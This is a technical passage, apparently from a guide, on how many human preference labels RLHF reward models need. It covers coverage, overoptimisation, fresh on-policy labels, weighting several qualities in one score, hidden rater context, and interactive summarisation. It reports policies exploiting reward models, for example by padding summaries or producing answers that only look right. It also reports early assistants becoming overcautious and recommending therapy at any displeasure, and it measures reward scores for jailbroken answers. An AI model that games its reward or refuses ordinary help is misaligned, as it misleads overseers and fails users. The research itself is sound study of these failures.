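This bound covers error only in the directions in which the compared outputs differed. If every pair contained two equally accurate summaries of different lengths, a million labels would establish the weight of length but provide no evidence about the weight of accuracy. If 1% of 64,000 pairs differed in accuracy, only 640 labels would provide evidence about its weight, and the error in that weight would be about ten times as large as if every pair had differed in accuracy.

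Poor coverage is especially dangerous when a policy then maximizes the estimated score, because an output that people have rarely compared can get too high a score by chance, and the policy will pick it. Zhu and colleagues construct an example with only four possible outputs in which choosing the one with the highest estimated score stays worse than the best choice by at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons people make.

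Their remedy is a pessimistic method that scores each policy by the lowest value consistent with the comparisons, then chooses the policy with the highest score. In the same example, the loss then shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. They see the penalty for drifting from the starting model as a practical version of the same idea.

OpenAI split each InstructGPT ranking into pairs before fitting the reward model. Zhu and colleagues show theoretically that splitting works, but that with enough data, fitting the whole ranking at once gives more precise estimates from the same human work.

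A developer can't use the formula to work out how many labels to order. It assumes that the features are fixed in advance and that the true reward is exactly a weighted sum of them, but a real reward model's features change during training. The formula also gets the effect of network size wrong. In OpenAI's summarisation experiment, larger reward models learned more from the same labels. The formula implies that the 6.7-billion-parameter model should need about twice as many comparisons as the 1.3-billion-parameter model, because its final layer has 4,096 features, twice as many as the smaller model's. The larger models' features were probably better suited to judging summaries, as BERT's were to the task in the earlier news experiment.

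### More answers or more prompts?

Coverage also matters when a developer decides which labels to add. In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on up to 11,000 mathematics questions, varying the number of questions and the number of answers to each. They then had each model choose the best of up to 64 new answers to a problem. For the same total number of labelled answers, models trained on more questions made better choices. For example, 11,000 questions with 5 answers each gave better results than 1,375 questions with 40 answers each, although both require 55,000 labels. Performance rose almost in a straight line as the researchers added questions.

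These labels recorded whether an answer was correct, so they weren't affected by differences in taste or by tired readers. With human labelers, new prompts would also cost more than extra answers to existing prompts, because people would have to read each new prompt. Varied prompts may still be worth the extra cost, but this experiment can't show how much of their advantage would remain with human labels.

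A better reward model also doesn't guarantee an equally large improvement in the policy. Hou and colleagues trained policies on more than 200,000 prompts. The reward kept rising, but results on most reasoning tests improved early and then levelled off. Across five tests, the average score rose from 50.7 before this training to at most 53.9 after it. Larger policies also benefited less. With the same reward model, the average gain on reasoning tests fell from 4.4 points for a policy with 9 billion parameters to 1.9 for one with 200 billion.

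A larger reward model helped with mathematics and code, but on a test of general conversation the smaller one produced the better policy. Hou and colleagues suggest that the larger network may have learned the noise in the human preference data, though they didn't test this directly. If it did, that would limit how far a bigger network can replace labels.

*Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) found that extra prompts can lower performance. The researchers used a selection method to choose newly collected prompts for training a policy. Performance fell noticeably when they raised the share of new prompts they used from 10% to 20% or 50%, which they attribute to a shortage of good prompts. The experiment varied the policy's training prompts rather than the number of preference labels, so it doesn't show that extra comparisons would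 also lower performance.

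## Why must labels be collected again as the model changes?

The first human comparisons usually cover outputs of the starting model. As training continues, the model produces outputs unlike any that people compared, and the reward model scores them less reliably. Eventually the true quality of the outputs falls while their scores keep rising, which researchers call overoptimisation. The usual remedy is to collect human comparisons of the new outputs and retrain the reward model on them.

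The evidence for the problem is strong. The evidence on how much fresh labels help is thinner, and the benefit varies by task.

### How training moves away from the labels

Suppose a starting model writes summaries of 20 to 50 words, and the longer ones are usually better because they leave out less. A reward model trained on people's choices then learns to score longer summaries higher. PPO makes high-scoring summaries more likely, so the policy's summaries grow to 60 words and then to 100. The reward model gives these its highest scores, although nobody has compared a 100-word summary with a 50-word one, and readers would find them padded. If people now compare the two lengths, they will choose the shorter summary, and a reward model retrained on those choices will stop rewarding the padding. Training can then continue until another such error appears.

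Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) also use answer length as their example in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They had seen trained policies write very long answers where a short one would have been better.

An ordinary accuracy test can miss such errors. If a reward model wildly overrates one output in 1,000, its accuracy on random pairs hardly changes. But a random sample of 1,000 outputs has a 63% chance of including at least one of these, and anyone who then picks the highest-scoring output will pick an overrated one. Training also makes high-scoring outputs more likely, so a rare error can become common.

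### Measuring overoptimisation

Measuring the effect with people would take thousands of judgements at many points in training, so Gao and colleagues used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT instead. They called it the gold model and treated its score as the truth. They used it to label pairs of outputs, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these labels. They then optimised against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

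They did this with PPO and with best-of-*n* sampling, in which the policy generates *n* answers and the one with the highest proxy score is selected. With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

The curves depend on how far the policy has moved from its starting point. The measure of this is the KL divergence, which is the average of the log ratio in the drift penalty described earlier. With $d$ as its square root, Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fit the gold score well:

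$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets how fast the score initially rises in the best-of-*n* curve, and $\beta$ sets how strongly overoptimisation lowers it. With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.3$, choosing the best of 43 answers improves the gold score by 0.83, the most possible with these values. Choosing the best of 60,000 improves it by only 0.16.

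The proxy's scores contain two kinds of error. The first is ordinary noise. The output with the highest score owes part of that score to noise, so its true quality is lower than the score suggests. If noise and true quality have equal variance, only half of the apparent improvement is real. But under Gao and colleagues' simple assumptions, noise can never make the gold score fall as the proxy's score rises. They attribute the fall mostly to the second kind of error, in which the proxy has learned a rule that stops working outside the range of its training pairs. Larger proxies had smaller values of $\beta$, so this error affected them less.

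In their experiments, the drift penalty stopped the policy earlier on the same curve but didn't improve the gold score at any given distance. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

Methods that train a policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, have the same weakness. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) measured quality by GPT-4's judgements and found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fitted those methods.

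The simulated setup leaves out human error, because the gold model's labels are correct by definition. People sometimes choose an output that only looks right, so optimising against their labels can favour such outputs even if the reward model predicts the labels perfectly.

### More labels or newer labels?

Training the reward model on more comparisons of the starting model's outputs delays overoptimisation. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Above that number, more comparisons gave higher gold scores and less overoptimisation. Training on the same comparisons four times gave the same gold score as training on them once, while training once on four times as many comparisons gave a much better score.

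The returns from adding comparisons shrink quickly, though. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons of answers from one fixed policy, labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. For each reward model, they found the value of *n* in best-of-*n* sampling that gave the highest gold score. The improvement at that *n* grew roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, although $\log M$ fitted almost as well.

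On that curve, going from 6,000 to 60,000 comparisons yields about 13% less improvement than going from 600 to 6,000. At the worked example's price of $9.40 per comparison, the smaller increase costs about $51,000 and the larger one about $508,000.

Aouad and colleagues' theory also suggests that the KL divergence a dataset can support in training grows with the logarithm of the dataset's size, so doubling the comparisons lets a developer choose from only about twice as many answers before overoptimisation sets in. The proof assumes that nobody uses earlier results to decide which pairs to compare. Collecting fresh labels as the model changes breaks this assumption, and they leave that case for future work.

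Gao and colleagues do estimate the value of fresh labels, but by calculation rather than experiment. If developers divide the same total distance $d$ into $k$ rounds, and collect new labels and train a new reward model in each, the final gold score rises by

$$\beta\, d \log k$$

The improvement is proportional to $\beta$ because fresh labels correct rules that have stopped working but don't remove the loss from ordinary noise. The calculation assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round, which may require as many new labels each time. If it does, going from two rounds to four doubles both the labelling bill and the benefit, but going from four to eight doubles the bill again and raises the benefit by only 50%. The formula must also fail when the rounds become very short.

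### Tests of fresh labels

Ziegler and colleagues compared training with and without fresh human labels. In the offline version, people labelled only outputs of the original GPT-2. In the online version, they labelled outputs of the current policy throughout training, and the researchers retrained the reward model 19 times, each time on all the labels collected so far.

On summaries, with 60,000 labels for each version, labellers preferred the online policy to the offline one, whose summaries were often inaccurate. The paper's introduction gives the figure as 71% of the time on Reddit posts, but its results table gives 64% on Reddit posts and 65% on news articles. On the style tasks, with 5,000 labels for each version, online collection made almost no difference. Labellers preferred the online policy 50% of the time for cheerful text and 52% for descriptive text. Cheerfulness probably looks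 much the same in GPT-2's text and in the trained policy's, so the old labels still applied.

The result for summaries is less certain than it looks, partly because training runs varied so much. The judges also came from the same workforce that supplied the training labels, and these labellers liked copied sentences. A policy trained on fresher labels may simply have matched that preference more closely.

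Online collection also made the labels harder to check. By the time the vendor identified a poor worker, the reward model might already have trained on some of that person's labels. The researchers say they failed to notice and penalise the copying because of this difficulty. They recommended collecting labels in batches instead, by training the policy against a fixed reward model, buying comparisons of the new policy's outputs, and repeating the process.

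Before each new round of tuning Llama 2's chat model, Meta collected comparisons of answers from the latest versions. *Llama 2* (2023) explains that it did this because a reward model's accuracy "can quickly degrade" on kinds of output it hasn't seen. Labels arrived weekly, and Meta trained five successive versions of the chat model with RLHF. The reward models improved as the batches arrived, but each batch also enlarged the dataset, so the improvement can't be attributed to newer labels alone.

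*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) separates the two better, though its labels came from a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro instead of people. It trained a 9-billion-parameter policy in several ways. One version got all its labels on the starting model's answers. A second switched to the newest policy's answers after every 25,600 labels, and a third did so after every 64. For the same number of labels, the second and third did much better than the first. The paper's main result, that fewer than 20,000 labels matched 200,000 offline ones, comes from a fourth version that also chose which answers to compare, so fresh answers explain only part of it.

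With frequent updates, models trained by earlier online methods improved for a while and then collapsed. Asghari and colleagues had to change the training rule to prevent this.

### Matching the reward model to the policy

Fresh labels can't fix every mismatch. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) introduced *RewardBench 2*, a harder successor to RewardBench, and tested whether reward models that score well on it also train policies well. They used 17 reward models to train the same policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, with PPO. The policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests before this training.

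| Reward models | Score on RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 answers | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 built on models from the policy's own family, with matching training prompts | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| 2 built on the policy's starting model, with other training prompts | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| 3 built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

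(The table leaves out three matched reward models with very low scores. The last two columns use different sets of tests, so their numbers aren't comparable with each other.)

The reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored highest on the benchmark and were best at picking the best of 16 answers from the untrained policy, but they were the worst for PPO. This fits the mechanism described above, because picking among answers leaves the policy unchanged, while PPO changes it. In separate tests, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, found that among the best reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with worse results after RLHF.

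For preference labels, "on-policy" usually describes which model wrote the compared answers. In strict reinforcement-learning usage, on-policy data comes from the newest version of the policy, while Lambert uses the term for comparisons between outputs of the current family of models. Malik and colleagues use it differently, for reward models whose network and training prompts match the policy's.

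The difference affects whether a developer has to buy new labels. One of the reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct improved the policy by 2.3 points, while six matched models trained on the same comparisons improved it by 5.4 to 6.6. A team with this problem can use its existing labels to train a new reward model from a network in the policy's own family, which takes computing time but no human work.

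### What old and public labels are worth

A label becomes less useful as the policy's outputs grow less like the ones the label compares, so its age in months matters less than how much the policy has been trained since. A choice between two clumsy answers is little help in scoring the answers of a policy that no longer writes clumsily. For the same reason, a public dataset made from other models' outputs is usually less useful than its size suggests. If only a tenth of 160,000 public comparisons involve answers like the policy's, the dataset may be about as useful as 16,000 new labels for scoring those answers. Not having to buy those labels would still save $150,000 at the price in the worked example.

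Results on Meta's data suggest that a reward model can be much less accurate on answers unlike those it was trained on. A public reward model from the Open Assistant project matched people's choices in only 53.8% of Meta's helpfulness comparisons, barely better than guessing, but in 71.7% of OpenAI's summary comparisons. Meta's own helpfulness model scored 63.2% on the first set. Meta's model was also a different network, trained on labels that followed Meta's instructions, so unfamiliar answers explain only part of the gap.

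Old labels can still be useful, however. Meta first trained its reward models on about 1.5 million comparisons from public datasets, and kept some of them in the final mixture because it saw no sign that they did harm. It thought the variety might also make the reward model harder to exploit. In the RewardBench 2 experiments, a public collection called Skywork gave smaller improvements by itself, but adding it to the matching comparisons left the results after PPO about the same.

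A fixed dataset can also be enough for one round of training. Malik and colleagues compared their policies with one trained directly on the same fixed set of comparisons, without a separate reward model. That policy averaged 60.3, close to the best PPO result of 60.7. The nine matched reward models also produced nearly equal policies despite very different benchmark scores, so a more accurate reward model would probably have added little there. Lambert admits that the need for on-policy labels is "not well documented" and mainly cites the repeated rounds of RLHF used to train early versions of Claude and Llama 2.

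A developer with money for 50,000 comparisons therefore has a reason not to buy them all before training starts. The developer can train the first reward model on an initial batch and any suitable public data, then spend the rest of the budget on comparisons of later policies' outputs. These comparisons may be harder to judge, because a better policy is more likely to produce two good answers. Meta's helpfulness model agreed with people on 80.7% of the pairs where they had called one answer significantly better, but on only 54.7% of those where the difference was negligible or they were unsure. Ziegler and colleagues' results suggest, however, that a single early batch is enough for a task as simple as making text cheerful.

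## What is lost when many requirements are folded into one score?

A single score doesn't show how much each quality contributed to it. A reward model can therefore predict people's choices well even if it gives, say, too much weight to coverage and too little to accuracy. This mistake matters when an output improves on one quality and gets worse on another, and training can produce many such outputs. Learning the right weights takes more labels when the qualities usually rise and fall together.

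### What goes into a verdict on a summary

Stiennon and colleagues asked labellers to compare summaries on six qualities: capturing the essence of the post, clarity, accuracy, serving the post's purpose, brevity and style. Qualities earlier in the list generally counted for more, but the researchers gave no numerical weights. They told labellers that there were no "hard and fast rules" for trading one quality off against another, and that they would learn how to do this through practice and feedback. For news articles, the researchers told labellers to put less emphasis on fluent sentences and on matching the article's intent, so the weights differed even between two kinds of summary.

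In a separate evaluation, labellers rated summaries from 1 to 7 for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. These ratings showed that training on comparisons had improved coverage in particular, which the comparisons alone couldn't have shown.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a verdict as a list of qualities, each with a weight that depends on the prompt and the two answers. A reward model has to infer both the qualities and the weights from the choices alone.

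### Two sets of weights that fit the same labels

Suppose that a summary's reward is a weighted sum of two qualities:

$$r = w_c \times \text{coverage} + w_a \times \text{accuracy}$$

In every pair that people label, one summary scores 1 point higher on both coverage and accuracy. The difference in reward is then $w_c + w_a$, so the labels provide evidence only about the sum of the weights. Weights of 1.5 for coverage and 0.5 for accuracy fit the labels exactly as well as 0.5 and 1.5.

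| Comparison | Coverage | Accuracy | Reward difference, weights 1.5 and 0.5 | Reward difference, weights 0.5 and 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every labelled pair | +1 | +1 | +2 | +2 |
| New summary against old | +2 | −1 | +2.5 | −0.5 |

The new summary in the second row adds detail, some of it wrong. The model predicts that people will prefer this summary 92% of the time with the first set of weights and 38% of the time with the second. Another 10,000 labels on pairs of the original kind wouldn't help us choose between the two sets, and neither would an accuracy test on unseen pairs of that kind, because both sets give the same predictions for those pairs.

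A single label on the new pair can decide between the two sets if the judge never makes mistakes. If the judge's choices are as noisy as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, it takes about four or five labels on average to reach odds of 20 to 1.

Real qualities rarely move in perfect step, but a strong correlation is still expensive. In ordinary linear regression, if the differences in two qualities have a correlation of $\rho$, estimating either weight to a given precision takes

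$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

times as many observations as it would if they were uncorrelated. Comparisons follow roughly the same rule. A correlation of 0.5 raises the number by a third, 0.9 multiplies it by 5.3, and 0.99 multiplies it by 50. If 5,000 comparisons were enough for uncorrelated qualities, a correlation of 0.9 would raise the requirement to about 26,000, and the bill from $47,000 to about $250,000 at the price in the worked example.

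Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) use causal inference to reach the same conclusion in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*. Nobody can separate the effects of perfectly correlated qualities, and separating the effects of strongly correlated ones takes a lot of data. They recommend deliberately changing one characteristic of an answer and seeing how people's choices change.

Another option is to ask labellers about each quality directly. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024) reports simulations with six features in which adding questions about individual features gave more accurate rewards from fewer examples. The benefit was largest when only a few features mattered. However, the simulated users answered every question correctly, which real labellers wouldn't do.

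Irrelevant features and noisy labels can be obstacles too, alongside correlated qualities. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) found in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* that each could make a model learn the wrong reward, which then led to overoptimisation.

### Length as a confound

Longer summaries can cover more, so length often correlates with quality. In the experiments by Stiennon and colleagues, length explained about a third of the gap between the 6.7-billion-parameter policy trained on comparisons and a model of the same size trained only to imitate people. Even after a correction for length, labellers still preferred the policy's summaries to the original authors' about 65% of the time.

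The 6.7-billion-parameter reward model gave length more weight than people did. In a test, labellers made small edits that improved existing summaries. The model scored the edited version higher 82.8% of the time, and a separate group of people preferred it 84.1% of the time. When the edit also made the summary shorter, the figures fell to 62.6% for the model and 76.4% for people, widening the gap from about 1 percentage point to 14.

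The same reward model was very good at detecting one serious error. When researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, it scored the correct version higher 97.2% of the time. Its scores reflected accuracy, but they still gave too much weight to length.

A fixed penalty for every extra word could also cancel credit for coverage that readers want. Stiennon and colleagues point out that a shorter or a longer summary may be better, depending on how the reader weighs conciseness against coverage.

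*Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) warns that a reward model may learn to favour politer answers as a shortcut, for the same reason it may favour longer ones. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) tested reward models on several qualities and found that none ranked high on all of them. The paper suggests that the labels may concentrate on some qualities, or that current training methods balance those qualities poorly.

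### Helpfulness against harmlessness

Some requirements conflict. For example, clear instructions for robbing a bank are helpful to the person who asked for them, which also makes them harmful. Bai, Jones and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic collected separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness (*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2022). In one set of conversations, crowdworkers asked for help with a task and chose the more helpful and honest answer. In the other, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful answer, which the reward model learned to score lower.

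Researchers trained reward models on different mixtures of helpfulness and harmlessness labels, using 42,000 comparisons for each model. A model trained only on helpfulness did much worse than chance at predicting the harmlessness labels, and vice versa.

Early policies trained to be both helpful and harmless became overcautious. Some recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues think harmlessness was easier to learn, since refusing to answer takes little skill and earns a good harmlessness score. The policies had therefore reached very high harmlessness scores when they could still have become much more helpful.

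The labelling method made this worse. Crowdworkers had picked the more harmful answer, so the comparisons showed what to avoid but gave little guidance on what an excellent reply to a harmful request would look like. The researchers partly fixed the problem by including more helpfulness prompts in the policy's training. In effect, the mix of prompts had been setting the balance between the two requirements.

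The conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness reduced accuracy less in larger reward models. When Bai and colleagues made the harmlessness labels count ten times as much in training, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% for a model with 13 million parameters and by 1.5% for one with 52 billion. They suggest that a large model may first identify the kind of request and then score the answer accordingly.

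### Different tasks need different weights

Nath, Siledar and colleagues point out in *Leveraging Domain Knowledge for Efficient Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2024) that invention is welcome in creative writing but a fault in a factual answer. Similarly, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that the ideal summary is more concise than the ideal piece of creative writing. A reward model with a fixed bonus for brevity or a fixed penalty for invention can't suit all these tasks.

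Nath and colleagues conclude that the reward must vary with the task and that collecting human preferences for every task is impractical. For summaries of product reviews, they instead used seven qualities chosen with the help of experts.

One reward model can still serve several tasks. It reads the prompt as well as the answer, so it can learn to reward invention in a story and penalise it in a factual answer. When Bai and colleagues added OpenAI's summary comparisons to their own data, large reward models predicted each kind of label as accurately as models trained on that kind alone. But they had labels for both kinds of task. A model trained only on labels for factual answers can't learn from them that readers of fiction want something else.

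### When raters apply criteria the model can't see

Raters given the same prompt can disagree for reasons that aren't in the prompt. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but isn't in the reward model's input, such as who the rater was, which instructions they followed, and random lapses in judgement.

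Their example is a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Information about a grant for low-income students is valuable to a minority and a slight nuisance to everyone else. Suppose that 80% of users have high incomes and lose 1 point of usefulness when the answer includes it, while the other 20% gain 20 points. Including it raises average usefulness by

$$0.8 \times (-1) + 0.2 \times 20 = 3.2$$

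80% of the comparisons favour the answer that leaves out the information. The Bradley–Terry model fits them by scoring the answer with the information 1.39 points lower (the natural logarithm of 0.8/0.2). The score would be the same even if low-income students gained 2,000 points from the information, because each of them would still make only one choice per comparison.

With more than two options, the highest score may not go to the option most people like best. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, when people compare all pairs equally often, the fitted scores rank options by Borda count, a voting rule that counts how many pairwise comparisons each option wins. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example in which two people rank three colours red, green, blue, and three people rank them blue, red, green. Red wins 7 comparisons, blue 6 and green 2, so red gets the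 highest score even though three of the five people like blue best. If green weren't an option, blue would win. The order of two outputs can therefore depend on which other outputs people compared.

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a single score still ranks options by their average usefulness if hidden context acts like the same random noise on every option. But they prove that no method can always recover this ranking from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

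To test the effect of folding many requirements into one score, researchers trained reward models on Anthropic's labels without recording which requirement each label was for. They then measured how often each model gave the higher score to a jailbroken answer, meaning a harmful answer to a prompt designed to get around a chatbot's safeguards.

| Labels used for training | Higher score for the jailbroken answer | Accuracy on helpfulness labels | Variation explained by the text |
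|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% | 0.89 |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% | 0.77 |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% | 0.53 |

The last column comes from a modified reward model that estimates a range of scores for each answer instead of one number. The drop to 0.53 shows that something outside the text affected the mixed labels, and the method detected this without using the fact that there were two sets of instructions. Using the pessimistic end of each range cut the jailbreak figure to 13.4% in one version, with 66.2% accuracy on helpfulness. The researchers tested only the scores, so they didn't show that a chatbot trained on them would be safer. Their harmlessness model also did no worse than guessing on the helpfulness labels, so the conflict looks milder here than in Anthropic's experiments.

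Hidden context is harder to correct when raters write their own prompts. In an example from Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, medical experts ask about specialised topics and prefer answers full of jargon. The reward model may learn that specialised questions call for jargon, when the labels reflect the preferences of the people who asked. More labels collected the same way would repeat the pattern. Having other people also rate answers to the experts' questions would help to break it.

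Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how much average usefulness can be lost when users differ but developers fit one reward model, which represents what they call a "mythical user". They put each user's usefulness on a scale from 0 to 1 and assumed that each person follows a separate Bradley–Terry model. If every user supplies only one comparison, then for any training method there are cases where the best possible average is at least

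$$\frac{\beta}{2} \times \frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

times the average that the method achieves, however many users take part. Here $\beta$ measures how consistently people choose the option that is more useful to them. With $\beta = 5$, a person picks the best option over the worst 99.3% of the time, and the factor is about 2.5, so users can end up with only 40% of the achievable usefulness. Standard RLHF can do far worse when it must also keep the policy close to the starting model. These are worst cases that the researchers constructed mathematically, and they don't show how much real chatbot users lose.

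Having raters with different preferences may also make labels harder to use efficiently. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) tested methods that choose which comparisons to request. With real labels from a crowd, none of them did better than picking comparisons at random. The paper suggests that the raters may have had several different sets of preferences, but it didn't test this explanation.

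Unstated criteria may not explain all disagreement between labelers. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that people sometimes pick an answer because someone asked them to choose, without having any preference beforehand. A more detailed reward model can't recover a preference in those cases, because none existed.

### The case for a single score

A developer who scores accuracy and coverage separately still has to choose weights, or some other rule for combining the scores, because training requires a single ordering of answers. When one answer is more accurate and another covers more, that rule determines which one the algorithm makes more likely.

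Overall verdicts contain evidence about how much each quality matters, which separate ratings lack. Suppose a labeller rates one summary 2 points higher for coverage and the other 1 point higher for accuracy. Those ratings don't establish which summary is better, but an overall choice shows which one the labeller prefers. An overall choice can also reflect qualities that the developers forgot to list. Stiennon and colleagues told labellers who were rating overall quality to include anything else they felt was important.

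There is also a theoretical argument for using one number, which Lambert traces to a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1947. If a person can compare any two options, never chooses in circles and meets two further conditions of consistency, a single number for each outcome can represent all their preferences. Lambert objects that real preferences change over time, depend on how someone asks the question, sometimes go in circles, and have many dimensions. The last objection is weaker, because the theorem allows for any number of qualities as long as the person trades them off consistently. Someone choosing a flat may care about price, size and location and still be able to rank ten flats.

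If the weights are right and stay fixed, a single score loses nothing that matters for choosing between outputs. With weights of 0.5 for coverage and 1.5 for accuracy, a gain of 3 in coverage and a gain of 1 in accuracy each add 1.5 to the score. If the weights express what people want, outputs with equal weighted sums are equally good, and training should treat them equally. *BalCapRL* (2026), which presents a method for training models to caption images, instead counts the inability to distinguish such outputs as a loss of information.

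A later step in training can still discard useful information. GRPO, a popular algorithm, generates several answers to each prompt, subtracts the average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the spread of the rewards. Suppose there are two answers and two requirements, each worth 1 point. If one answer meets both requirements and the other meets neither, their rewards are 2 and 0. If the better answer meets only one requirement, the rewards are 1 and 0. After rescaling, the rewards are +1 and −1 in both cases, so GRPO encourages the better answer equally in each. *GDPO* (2026) avoids this by rescaling the reward for each requirement before adding them. The problem is how GRPO rescales the total, so it isn't an argument against having a total.

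The weights are also hard to choose because qualities that vary together increase each other's influence on a weighted sum, as *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) shows. Suppose coverage, level of detail and accuracy have equal weights and equal spread, coverage and detail have a correlation of 0.8, and accuracy is unrelated to either. The total then varies 1.8 times as strongly with coverage as with accuracy. The extra influence is a mistake if detail is mostly a second measure of coverage, but it may be what the developer wants if readers value detail for its own sake.

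A single score also makes it expensive to change how much each requirement counts. If a developer decides that accuracy should count for more, they can't adjust the existing scores, because the scores don't show how much accuracy contributed. The old comparisons reflect the old priorities too, so the developer may have to buy new ones.

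## Can a summariser be trained from ten preferences, or a thousand?

Ten preferences can improve a summary of one topic for one reader. About a thousand can be enough to train a reward model if experts have already listed the qualities that matter. In both cases, the comparisons supply only a small part of the information the system uses. The rest comes from a hand-written formula, existing summaries or another language model, so counting only the labels can understate a method's cost.

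### Ten choices about one topic

*APRIL* (Gao, Meyer and Gurevych, 2018) describes a system that summarises about ten news articles on the same topic in 100 words. (The lead author is not the Gao behind the overoptimisation experiments.) The system is extractive, meaning it copies whole sentences from the articles instead of writing new ones.

It also starts from scratch for every topic. In a longer version of the work, *Preference-based Interactive Multi-Document Summarisation*, Gao, Meyer and Gurevych (2019) explain that the name of Kennedy's assassin belongs in a summary about the assassination but matters less in one about Kennedy's childhood, and that a reader who has studied the case for years wants different facts from a newcomer. They therefore learn one reader's ranking of the possible summaries of one set of articles, rather than training a general reward model.

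The 2019 version begins by making 5,000 candidate summaries from randomly chosen sentences. It represents each candidate $y$ with 200 numbers, $\phi(y)$, which record the pairs of neighbouring words it contains. The reader then sees two candidates and picks the better one. In each later round, the program keeps the newer of the two and pairs it with the candidate least similar to it, so ten rounds require reading 11 summaries instead of 20.

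The program uses the Bradley–Terry model to turn these choices into a weight for each of the 200 numbers. Ten choices can't determine 200 weights, so the score also includes a formula, $h$, that researchers had written earlier. The formula needs no human-written summary to compare with. It rewards a candidate for covering the articles' content and penalises repetition. The combined score is

$$U(y) = (1-\beta)\,h(y) + \beta\, w\cdot\phi(y)$$

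where $w$ holds the learned weights and $\beta$ sets how much the reader's choices count. In the 2019 experiments $\beta$ was 0.5.

After the reader's last choice, a reinforcement-learning program searches for the best summary. It adds one sentence at a time and receives a reward only when the summary is complete, equal to the number of candidates that the learned score ranks lower. The search runs through 3,000 summaries in half a minute to two minutes on an ordinary workstation and needs no further choices from the reader.

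APRIL differs from the earlier interactive method, SPPI (structured prediction from partial information), mainly in separating the learning from the search. SPPI uses each choice for a single small adjustment and then discards it. In tasks such as translation, it needed hundreds of thousands of choices, even from a simulated user who never made mistakes. APRIL reuses every choice, because it learns a scoring function from the choices and applies it to every summary the search produces.

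### How reliable are the readers?

Gao and colleagues tested how often people pick the better summary by giving 12 people ten pairs each. The researchers measured quality by ROUGE, a word-overlap score, which they put on a scale from 0 to 10. The summaries in a pair differed by between 1 and 7 points.

The participants took 43 seconds on average to compare two summaries. They took 102 seconds to mark the important word pairs in a single summary, as users of an earlier system had to do. They also rated comparing as easier to use, at 3.8 out of 5 against 2.4 for marking word pairs.

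They were much more reliable when the quality gap was wide. In one pair with a gap of about 1 point, 7 of the 12 chose the summary with the higher ROUGE score. In another with a gap of about 5, all 12 did. The researchers fitted this curve to the results:

$$P(\text{choosing the better summary}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\text{gap}/2.14}}$$

It predicts that people agree with ROUGE 61% of the time when the gap is 1 point, 80% when it is 3, and 91% when it is 5. Some of the disagreements may be errors in ROUGE rather than mistakes by the reader.

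The curve helps explain why the 2019 version shows dissimilar summaries. These are more likely to differ in quality, so the answer is more likely to be reliable. Comparing them also gives the program information about a different region of the possible summaries. The 2018 version asked about the candidates whose estimated quality was most uncertain. That worked well with a perfect simulated user, but its advantage over SPPI's method of choosing pairs disappeared when the simulated user was very noisy.

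Noise in the user's choices greatly reduces their benefit in this setting. In the 2018 simulations, the formula alone ranked the candidates with a correlation of 0.30 to their true order. A hundred choices from a perfect user raised the correlation to 0.59, compared with 0.47 for a slightly noisy user and 0.33 for a very noisy one. Adjusted for the different scales, the 12 participants' noise levels fall between those of the slightly noisy and very noisy users.

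### How much ten choices improve a summary

The 2019 simulations used the fitted curve to imitate real readers. On 50 topics from a standard news collection, the finished summaries had these average ROUGE-1 scores, which count shared single words:

| Choices per topic | SPPI | APRIL |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.2 | 37.3 |
| 10 | 37.3 | 38.8 |
| 50 | 37.6 | 39.6 |
| 100 | 38.1 | 40.7 |

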